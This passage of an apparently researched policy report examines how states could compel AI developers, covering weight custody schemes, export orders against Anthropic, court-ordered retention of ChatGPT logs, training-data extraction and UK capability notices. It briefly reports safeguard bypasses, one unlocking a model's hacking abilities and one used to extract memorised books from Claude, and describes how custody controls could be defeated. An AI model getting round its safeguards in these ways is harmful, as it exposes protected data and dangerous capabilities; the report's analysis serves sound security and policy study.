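The Defense Production Act carries criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects that a company would probably obey an order under protest and immediately ask a court to block it. He adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic did not give in, and the Pentagon carried out its other threat instead, so the questions about the act remained unanswered.

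The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December in a stopgap spending bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The act was still in use on 8 October, when the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million under it for oil refineries.

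If Congress lets the act lapse on 11 December, the government will lose most of this power, at least for a while. During a lapse in late 2025, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority status, though they could arguably still place orders under existing ones.

A longer renewal might also narrow the power. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the act to September 2031 and restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August. The restriction may not help an AI developer much, because the president declares national emergencies.

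### Publishing the weights

A developer can also publish its weights instead of locking them, which lets users run the model on their own machines. Vagle reports that such open-weight models are surging in popularity in the United States and elsewhere.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot comply with several kinds of order. It cannot take the model back from people who have downloaded it, or cut off one user at a government's request. It never receives the conversations of people who run the model themselves, so it cannot hand them over.

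But publication also gives up the control over how the model is used that Anthropic was trying to keep. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing it on someone else's computer. A defence ministry, or anyone else with enough computing power, could download the model, retrain it to remove its restrictions and use it for autonomous weapons without contacting the developer. And since publication covers only the released version, a government that wanted a better model could still order the developer to provide the next one.

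## Custody arrangements that could limit access to model weights

A developer that keeps its weights private can arrange their custody so that no single person or company can copy them. This takes several locks, because each lock has someone who can open it. The example used here is a model whose weights fill one terabyte, which is 500 billion weights at two bytes each.

### Encrypted weights and a guarded key

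The developer starts by encrypting the stored weights with a data key and encrypting that key with a master key held in a key service, as in ordinary cloud storage. This prevents a government that seizes the disks from reading the weights. It does not prevent the developer from complying with an order to hand them over, because the developer's staff can use the key service to decrypt them.

A second lock makes the key service give the data key only to protected hardware that is running approved code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the procedure. (Pattern Labs is a security company that now calls itself Irregular.)

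The attestation works as it does on Apple's AI servers, except that the key service, rather than a user's phone, checks it. If the program's measurement is on the service's list of approved programs, the service sends the data key encrypted so that only that program can decrypt it.

An engineer who logs in to the server can no longer copy the weights, and neither can the cloud company's staff, unless they attack the hardware. To obey an order for a copy, somebody has to change the list of programs that can receive the decryption key from the key service. Who can change the list depends on where that service runs, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three possible locations.

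The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient option for managing the key that decrypts the weights. But an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could get the weights "with a simple policy edit", and an administrator under orders could make the same edit. If the developer runs the key service on its own machine, an intruder in the cloud account can't change the rules, but the developer still can. The last option is to run the key service inside the protected hardware, where the key is created and never leaves. RAND, a research organisation, defined five security levels for weights in 2024, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the top two effectively require this option.

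These arrangements do not constrain a developer that kept a readable copy of the weights after training. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider keeping the weights even from their owner. The developer could encrypt the finished model and destroy every readable copy, or it could train the model inside protected hardware from the start. They do not work out how to train a model that way.

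### Outside approval for new software

A government could also order the developer to write a program that exports the weights and add it to the approved list. The third lock lets outsiders decide which programs are approved. For example, five independent organisations could hold shares of the master key, with any three shares enough to use it.

Each holder reads the source code of any new program from the developer, compiles it and compares its hash with the measurement in the attestation. A holder that approves the program applies its key share to the encrypted data key and encrypts the result for the protected server. The server combines three of these results to get the data key, which no holder sees.

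Under this arrangement, the developer cannot carry out a secret order on its own, because three outside holders would have to approve any software that sends the weights out. Three holders acting under orders could still approve such software, so under the reach rule no government should be able to compel more than two of them. The holders also gain power over the developer, since any three of them can stop it from restarting its own model by refusing approval.

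Servers restart too often for the holders to consider every request properly. They could more realistically approve each version of the program once and let a key service in protected hardware supply keys to every machine that runs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed program could load many different models without frequent changes, which would keep the amount of code to read manageable. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it.

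### A limit on outgoing data

Approved software can still have a flaw that leaks the weights, so the fourth lock caps how fast data can leave the servers. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it over a link that carries 10 billion bits a second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A lower cap lengthens that time in proportion.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
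| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A bandwidth cap works because weights are large and written answers are small. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens, enough for 600 people to receive 50 tokens a second each. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* mentions proposals to protect weights in this way. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, study a similar cap for stopping groups of chips from joining a secret training run. They think it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

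With outgoing data capped at one megabit per second, a single group of servers would take 93 days to leak a one-terabyte model. But a popular model runs on many groups, and if 100 of them each leaked a different part at that rate, the whole model would be out in 22 hours. The cap is most useful against a thief who fears discovery. It is less useful against a court, which can wait 93 days or order the developer to raise the cap or carry a disk out of the building.

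### What a state could order

These protections were designed against thieves and dishonest insiders. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers the case of a developer whose private model runs on a customer's machines, where the design is meant to stop the customer's administrators from reading the weights in memory or on disk. It lists several threats that the design does not protect against, including a harmful program supplied by the developer, a compromised administrator of the key service, and physical attack. A thief would find any of these hard to arrange, but a state with power over the right company could order them.

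| Who receives the order | What they could do | What might still prevent a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hand over a readable copy left from training, or submit a program that exports the weights | Earlier destruction of every readable copy, and holders who refuse the program |
| Cloud company | Let technicians attack the machines by hand | Tamper-resistant hardware, and inspectors in the building |
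| Chip maker | Sign a false attestation for an ordinary computer | A list of machines that the holders have inspected, or a second signature from a maker in another country |
| Key holders | Approve the release | Enough holders outside the state's reach |

The chip maker's row is the most worrying because the key holders could all be honest and still release the key to a fake machine. If an American developer rents American servers with Nvidia chips, one government can send the first three orders. Foreign key holders would then protect the weights only if they could check the hardware themselves. None of the locks prevents the cloud company from switching off the machines.

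The strictest standard for protecting weights is SL5, which is named after RAND's top security level and meant to withstand the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders among the project's more than 50 participants. They are sensible people to consult about foreign spies, but some of them might send or receive an access demand.

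The 2026 standard calls for more than a developer can buy today. Its chapter *Security Architecture* notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. Protected hardware for AI systems ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth, so most of the work on both remains to be done.

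Protecting model weights requires protecting every machine that holds them, and developers use several kinds of chip. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing.

Even if custody of the weights were perfect, a state with enough computing power could demand the training code, question the staff and train a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can keep its weights on guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents and employees' heads. The paper adds that protecting this know-how at the top two levels might require help from the national security community. A developer that accepts such help against foreign governments will probably become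 more exposed to its own government.

### Models that nobody holds whole

A more radical scheme divides the model itself among the participants. Each one holds a block of consecutive layers, runs it and passes the result to the next participant. Because each participant works with readable weights, the scheme avoids most of the computational overhead of multi-party computation, but each participant can copy its own block.

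*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) gave the name "protocol models" to models that people can train together but run only through the shared network. By its definition, extracting a usable copy must take more computing power than retraining the model. The motive was commercial, since participants can charge for a model only if nobody can take a usable copy.

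When a model's weights are split into blocks held by different participants, one participant could collect every block by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes how to prevent this by continually changing the blocks so that old and new ones don't fit together. Suppose the first participant in a toy model multiplies by 6 and the second by 7, so the model multiplies by 42. If their numbers change to 3 and 14, the model still multiplies by 42, but a participant who combined the old 6 with the new 14 would have a model that multiplies by 84.

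- The participants pick the random number 2. The first multiplies its weight by 2 and the second divides by 2, giving 12 and 3.5. The model still multiplies by 42.
- Later they pick 5, which gives 60 and 0.7. The product is again 42.
- A cheat who copied the 12 earlier and the 0.7 later has a model that multiplies by 8.4.

The real system uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, and the participants delete them after use. Long and colleagues tested it on two language models, the larger with about a billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text as well as before. Changing the blocks every 30 seconds made answers 3% slower and used 10% more graphics memory. Training took 1.6% longer.

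The researchers also tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched blocks by training it further. This took at least 60% of the text needed to train one from scratch. That is a strong deterrent to a small group, but it does not meet the 2024 definition, and a government that could afford to train the model could afford to repair it.

The larger problem is the assumption that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines. Suppose a model has 8 blocks, with each block on 10 randomly chosen machines, and one government can compel the owners of a fraction p of all machines. The chance that it can reach at least one copy of every block at the same moment is about

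(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)⁸.

This is about 7 in a billion for p = 1% and about 80% for p = 30%. Blocks copied at the same moment fit together, so the government would have the whole model. A country that hosts much of the world's AI hardware could well reach 30%. The government could also order participants to save the random matrices instead of deleting them, and use them to match blocks copied at different times.

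Choosing who holds each block of the model would be safer than accepting anyone who joins, because the developer could put at least one block, with all its copies, outside each government's reach. But large models pass a lot of data between blocks, and the SL5 standard's *Open Questions* leaves open whether long-distance links can be secured against states. If they can't, large transfers would have to travel on physical media, which might rule out training across distant sites.

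### Joint custody by several states

Governments could themselves act as custodians. The closest proposals come from research on how countries might check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Scher and Thiergart discuss data centres that every party trusts not to leak secrets, and suggest keeping a model's weights inside one closely monitored site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) describes two approaches to protected computing whose behaviour other parties could verify.

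Under joint custody, inspectors from three countries might guard a site, and two of the three governments would have to agree to release the key that decrypts the weights. If the host country's police entered, the inspectors could cut the power, which would erase the decrypted weights from memory. The host government would then need a second government's consent to restart the servers. This assumes that the inspectors act faster than the police and that the hardware resists tampering.

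No site for joint custody of a commercial model exists. According to MIRI, engineers have built prototypes of network taps, which record the data going in and out of a group of chips so that inspectors can check what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they examined need years of research before they can be used. Joint custody would also make the developer dependent on the governments whose demands it wants to resist, and two of them could agree to open the model without the developer's consent.

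### Sending weights and shares abroad

American export law affects all these arrangements. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) confirmed a year later that it was still in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the export classification for model weights among the parts removed.

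The United States currently has no export classification written for model weights, but exporting them can still be restricted. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone access to weights probably counts as releasing "technology", which general export law covers. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country.

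A single key share is easier to defend, because it reveals nothing about the weights. The bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Nobody seems to have tested this argument on key shares, and it would fail if enough shares reached foreign holders who also had the encrypted weights. A block of a divided model is harder still to defend, because its weights are readable.

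The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file reports. A developer's own subsidiary could therefore qualify for the exemption. An American court would find it much harder to reach an independent local custodian, but that custodian would need a licence.

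### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government can also impose a control on one company overnight. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter covering that model and Mythos 5, a version for selected security partners that has fewer safeguards. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

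Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and applied even to the company's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

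The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the method unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that its older and weaker models could find the same software flaws. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. This order came in a private letter, and a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

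The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says the government dropped its order to stop providing the model after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including giving officials expanded access to its most advanced models before release.

None of the four locks would have helped Anthropic, because the government did not ask for a copy of the weights. Custodians abroad might have made its position worse. Sending the weights to a new server in Germany would have required a licence, and foreign custodians who already had the model could have kept it running against the government's wishes. Some customers might want that, but if the model really had been dangerous, this arrangement would have stopped an elected government from withdrawing it.

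The order's legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had long advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. A win on that point would do little for a developer that wants to store weights abroad, because the argument is that users who send prompts never receive the model, whereas a foreign custodian would receive it.

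## Training data and user conversations

A state investigating a person rather than a model will usually want text, which an AI developer keeps in three stores. The training corpus is the enormous collection of documents the model learned from. Tuning data is material, such as old support emails, that business customers upload to adapt a model to their own work. Conversations are users' prompts and the model's answers. A developer can do without most old conversations, and a business customer can keep the encryption key to its own tuning data. The training corpus is harder to do without, because the developer needs it in readable form to train its next model.

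### A warrant that started from two prompts

In the child abuse case where a suspect shared ChatGPT prompts with an undercover officer, US Homeland Security agents had struggled for about a year to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data*, described the resulting warrant as the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data.

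*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. The supporting affidavit gave two of the user's distinctive prompts and the answers to them, and the government wanted the user's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI apparently replied with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and the government has arrested a suspect.

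Pfefferkorn points out that only one account was likely to match. Police have sent Google much broader requests, such as for everyone who searched for a particular street address, which could include an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. Google received so many similar requests for people's locations that it stopped storing Android users' location history. OpenAI could likewise stop storing prompts, or store them in a form that it can't search. Its policy of requiring police to identify an account unambiguously gives it grounds to refuse a request, but doesn't make it unable to comply.

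The legal protection for prompts is also unsettled. Stanford CIS (2026) notes that the affidavit cites the Stored Communications Act, the law at issue in Microsoft's Dublin case. If courts decide that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, its limits on disclosure won't protect users' conversations with them.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted chat logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. These are private lawsuits, but a judge's order binds a company no matter who requested it.

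On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI had been erasing deleted chats within 30 days, so a chat that a user deleted on 1 April was gone before the order. If a chat deleted on 1 May was still on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI had to keep it. From then on, deleting a chat removed it from the user's account but not from OpenAI's storage.

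The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of the API through which other companies' software sends prompts to OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. Some API customers had a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order didn't affect these customers because OpenAI had no prompts or answers of theirs to preserve.

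Law360 reported that a district judge refused to overturn the preservation order on 26 June. The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty as of 26 September, after 136 days. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. An American user's deleted chats could therefore remain stored after the continuing duty ended. OpenAI also had to go on preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites.

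Deletion therefore protects only data deleted before an order arrives, and a company may have to stop deleting even earlier, once a lawsuit begins. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of destroying billions of conversations after the Times sued, and of continuing to delete some after Judge Wang's order. They want the court to find that the logs would have shown systematic copying. An American court can tell a jury to assume that evidence was unfavourable to a company that destroyed it to keep it from the other side. OpenAI replied in August that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

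### Twenty million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to read the logs. They first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, by OpenAI's account, then asked for a sample of 120 million and eventually accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the sample was a random selection of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. These conversations predate the preservation order, and OpenAI had them because it ordinarily keeps tens of billions of logs.

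OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and in December refused to reconsider, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose calls had been secretly recorded. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* adds that he relied on the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the logs.

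The protection offered by redaction proved negotiable. OpenAI's first version, delivered in December, had more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that by early November Judge Stein had not ruled on whether either side should win without a trial.

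In May 2025 OpenAI's witness in the dispute, Vincent Monaco, swore that the company's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content, and that building one would be very costly. The news organisations say his second deposition, in April 2026, revealed that OpenAI had already built such tools and used them to look for their articles. This is an opponent's account, and much of the testimony is redacted in the public version. If the account is right, OpenAI can now do what Monaco said it could not, and tools that find newspaper text in millions of chats could probably also find a suspect's prompt.

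### Four ways to keep fewer readable chats

| Method | Stored chats an order can obtain | What a further order could require | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | None | Start recording | OpenAI's API, for customers with an agreement |
| Short retention | Recent ones | Stop deleting | ChatGPT's Temporary Chat |
| Storage under the user's key | Ciphertext | Copy new prompts before encrypting them | Proton's chatbot, Lumo |
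| Processing without logs | None | Run new server software that copies prompts | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |

Zero retention is the easiest of these to adopt, but it depends on how the provider configures its servers. A court could order the provider to change that configuration for one customer, as the Swiss authorities did when they made ProtonMail log an activist's IP address. Apple's Private Cloud Compute makes such a change harder to hide, because the user's phone checks the server's software. Google and Meta run similar services.

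Companies commonly keep conversations for a short time so that they can investigate abuse. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes (Tronco, 2026, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*), and an investigator can still obtain that copy before OpenAI deletes it.

Encrypting chat history with the user's key lets people keep old chats that the provider can't read. Lumo's servers still need each new prompt in readable form, so this encryption works best when the servers also keep no logs. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, combines the two by running the model in protected hardware and encrypting the history with keys from the user's device.

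### What became of OpenAI's encryption plan

OpenAI was considering encryption for temporary chats in August 2025. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) pointed out that this is difficult because OpenAI is itself a party to the conversation. That November, during the dispute over the 20 million chats, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company's long-term plans included client-side encryption. This would encrypt messages on the user's device and help keep them "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". He promised more details "in the very near future".

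In October 2026 OpenAI introduced locked chats, which hide selected conversations behind a four-digit PIN. The feature is for people who share a screen or a computer, and is not what Stuckey described. Tronco reports that locking a chat doesn't add end-to-end encryption, change how long OpenAI keeps the chat or override legal obligations.

Anyone who forgets the PIN loses the locked chats permanently, and OpenAI's support team says it can't recover them. But in business workspaces, the same chats still appear in the conversation logs available to the employer, so the permanent loss could mislead users into thinking the PIN works like an encryption key.

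Real client-side encryption would have to work around ChatGPT's memory, which draws on earlier conversations. The user's device could decrypt the relevant passages and send them with each new prompt, but they would be readable on the server while it answered. Under Stuckey's plan, automated systems would also look for serious misuse and a small team of people could review what those systems found, so OpenAI could still read some conversations.

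### Tuning data under the customer's key

A company that tunes a published model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. To tune a developer's private model, it can use protected hardware and a key it controls.

The customer encrypts its training examples, and its key manager gives the key only to an attested tuning program. The program decrypts the examples, tunes the model, encrypts the result under the customer's key and erases the readable copies. A server that later needs the tuned model must request the key again, and the customer can refuse.

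LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, the add-on can consist of two 4,096 by 8 grids, which is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Everything the model learned from the customer is then in a separate file. When the customer withdraws the key, the developer has an encrypted add-on, encrypted examples and an unchanged base model.

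As with any external key manager, withdrawing the key can't undo an earlier disclosure, and the customer still has to check what the attested program does with the data. A customer that destroys its key after receiving a preservation order faces the same risk of sanctions as a company that deletes its logs.

### Training on data that stays on phones

Developers assemble most of a large model's corpus on their own servers, where courts can order access to it. In the Times case, OpenAI let the plaintiffs' experts inspect its training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. Deleting the corpus also creates legal risk, and authors suing OpenAI plan a separate motion over its destruction of book-related data.

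A developer can train a model on some personal data without collecting it. In federated learning, the server sends a model to many phones. Each phone trains it a little on the owner's data and returns only the changes to the weights, which the server averages. Google has used this since 2017 to improve word suggestions in its phone keyboard.

However, the changes can reveal the data. A very small model might multiply each input by a weight, add the results and then add a constant. After one training example, the change to each weight is proportional to the error times that weight's input, and the change to the constant is proportional to the error alone. If the inputs were 3 and 7 and the error was 2, the changes are 6, 14 and 2. The server can divide the first two by the third to recover 3 and 7. Larger models and bigger batches of examples make recovering the data harder, but not always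 impossible.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the total of the individual changes. Suppose Alice's, Bob's and Carol's phones have the changes 5, 8 and 3 and do arithmetic modulo 97. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Alice and Bob share 40, Alice and Carol share 70, and Bob and Carol share 25.

- Alice sends 5 + 40 + 70 = 115, which is 18.
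- Bob sends 8 − 40 + 25 = −7, which is 90.
- Carol sends 3 − 70 − 25 = −92, which is 5.

The server adds 18, 90 and 5 to get 113, or 16 modulo 97, which is the correct total because the random numbers cancel out. If Carol's phone loses its connection, her random numbers won't cancel, so real systems use Shamir's method to give the other phones shares of the secrets that generate those numbers.

A developer under orders could have its server put Alice in a group with 99 fake phones. The developer would know the fake phones' changes and could subtract them from the total to get hers. Because it also writes the app, it could make the app send her text directly. Federated learning also doesn't suit the largest models, which are too big to train on phones.

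### Recovering training text from the weights

Even if a developer deletes its training corpus, some of the text remains in the model, because language models memorise some passages, especially ones that appear many times in the training data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on prompts asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, some of which included people's contact details.

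Anyone who has the weights can search for such text more systematically, because no filter or refusal gets in the way. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a short passage from a book and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, this probability was above one half, which requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each correct token (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5).

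Private models have the same weakness. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and recovered 95.8% of the same book almost word for word. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. All three models date from early 2025.

Models rarely reproduce training text verbatim by accident. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 833,000. The news organisations dispute that the sample is representative. The count also covers only what ordinary users came across, whereas an investigator with the weights would be searching on purpose.

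The weights can't contain the whole training corpus. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models like GPT store about 3.6 bits per weight. They tested fairly small models, but at that rate a model with 500 billion weights could store about 225 gigabytes. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 60,000 gigabytes, so about 0.4% of it would fit, though compression might raise that somewhat. A private email that appeared once is much less likely to be recoverable than a famous novel. Tuning data is at greater risk of being recovered, because developers often train the model on a small set of examples several times.

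### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, and let S be any set of possible models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

A small ε means that the model would probably be much the same without that record. δ allows for a very small chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose ε is 2, δ is negligible, and an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that Alice's record was in the training data. Studying the weights can multiply the odds by at most e², or about 7.4, which would raise the probability to no more than about 7%.

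To train a model with differential privacy, the developer computes each record's effect on the weights separately, shrinks any effect above a fixed size and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the contribution of any single record but also makes the model learn less from all of them. In 2025, Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, limiting the privacy loss (ε) to at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

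VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each 1,024-token passage rather than to each person. If the same secret appears in five passages, the guarantee for the secret weakens to an ε of 10. An investigator's odds that the secret was in the training data could then rise by a factor of up to 22,000, so the guarantee offers very little protection. A developer therefore has to remove duplicates first or treat everything from one person as a single record, which requires more noise or many more people. Differential privacy also limits only what the model's weights reveal, so an order for the training files would still obtain them in full.

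## Orders to build access, and withdrawal from a market

A company that has deleted its logs or no longer holds its keys usually still writes the software, so a state can order it to change the design. Judge Pym ordered this for one phone in the San Bernardino case. Britain has a standing procedure for such orders, and in November 2026 a tribunal confirmed that the government had used it on Apple.

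### How Britain issues a technical capability notice

The procedure for technical capability notices is in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A notice requires a company to keep or build the means to help when the authorities later bring a warrant or a demand for communications data, but it does not itself give them access to anyone's data.

1. Officials consult the company, often informally at first. They must discuss how the capability would work.
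2. The Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, weighs the likely benefits, the number of users, the technical feasibility, the cost and other effects on the company. The minister must consider the notice necessary and its demands proportionate.
3. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a senior judge, reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality. If the judge refuses approval, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, to decide.
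4. The company receives a written notice with a deadline. It must comply, and it may not tell anyone that the notice exists without the minister's permission.
5. The company can ask the minister for a review, and need not carry out the disputed part in the meantime. A technical board examines feasibility and cost, and a Judicial Commissioner examines proportionality.
6. The minister then revokes, changes or confirms the notice. Changing or confirming it requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval.
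7. The notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it, again with a judge's approval, or adds new requirements.

The judges apply the principles of judicial review, so they mainly ask whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable. They must also consider privacy carefully. The government must contribute to the company's costs.

A notice can require a company to remove "electronic protection" applied by the company or on its behalf. According to the Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025), this means the company must keep the ability to remove encryption when served with a warrant, and only where that is reasonably practicable. The duty does not cover encryption applied by anyone else, so a customer who encrypts files with another company's program before uploading them keeps that protection even if the storage provider receives a notice. The code also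 exempts services with fewer than 10,000 users from building interception or hacking capabilities.

The law covers webmail, messaging and cloud storage offered to people in Britain, wherever the company is based. It could plausibly cover an AI chatbot too, because its definition of a communication includes signals "between a person and a thing". It is less suited to obtaining model weights, because a notice has to support powers that Parliament designed mainly for communications. The government can ask a court to enforce a notice against a company abroad if the notice concerns interception or communications data, but not if it concerns only the hacking of devices.

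### Warning the government about planned changes

Parliament amended the Act in 2024 so that the minister can also require a company to give advance warning of changes to its service. This applies only to companies that have already helped with a warrant or similar demand. The minister must consult the company, but does not need a judge's approval.

The code's examples include a company that cuts its data retention from six months to seven days. Adding encryption may also count, but ordinary security patches do not. An AI developer under such a notice might therefore have to tell the Home Office before it stopped storing chats.

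A notification notice gives the minister no veto, but it does give the minister time to issue a capability notice. If the company then asked for a review, another 2024 amendment would forbid it to make any change that reduced its ability to help until the review ended. The Home Office wanted this freeze so that investigators would not lose a capability during a review. The industry group techUK objected in its *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing* that the proposals could in effect let the government stop companies from improving their services. A judge would still have to approve the capability notice, so the government can't block a new feature entirely on its own. But if the feature would reduce the company's ability to help, the company can no longer launch it while the notice is under review.

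### Apple's first notice

According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the Home Office secretly gave Apple a notice in January 2025 that covered iCloud users worldwide. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, iCloud's optional end-to-end encryption. The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February, and later that month Apple stopped offering this encryption to new users in Britain.

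Apple says on its support page that it "cannot disable ADP automatically" for users who had already turned on Advanced Data Protection (ADP), as quoted by Tsai in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026). They must turn it off themselves to keep using their iCloud accounts. Apple's design gave these users some protection against a change of policy, though Apple can still make them choose between the encryption and the account. By 21 November 2026 it had set no deadline for turning ADP off, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

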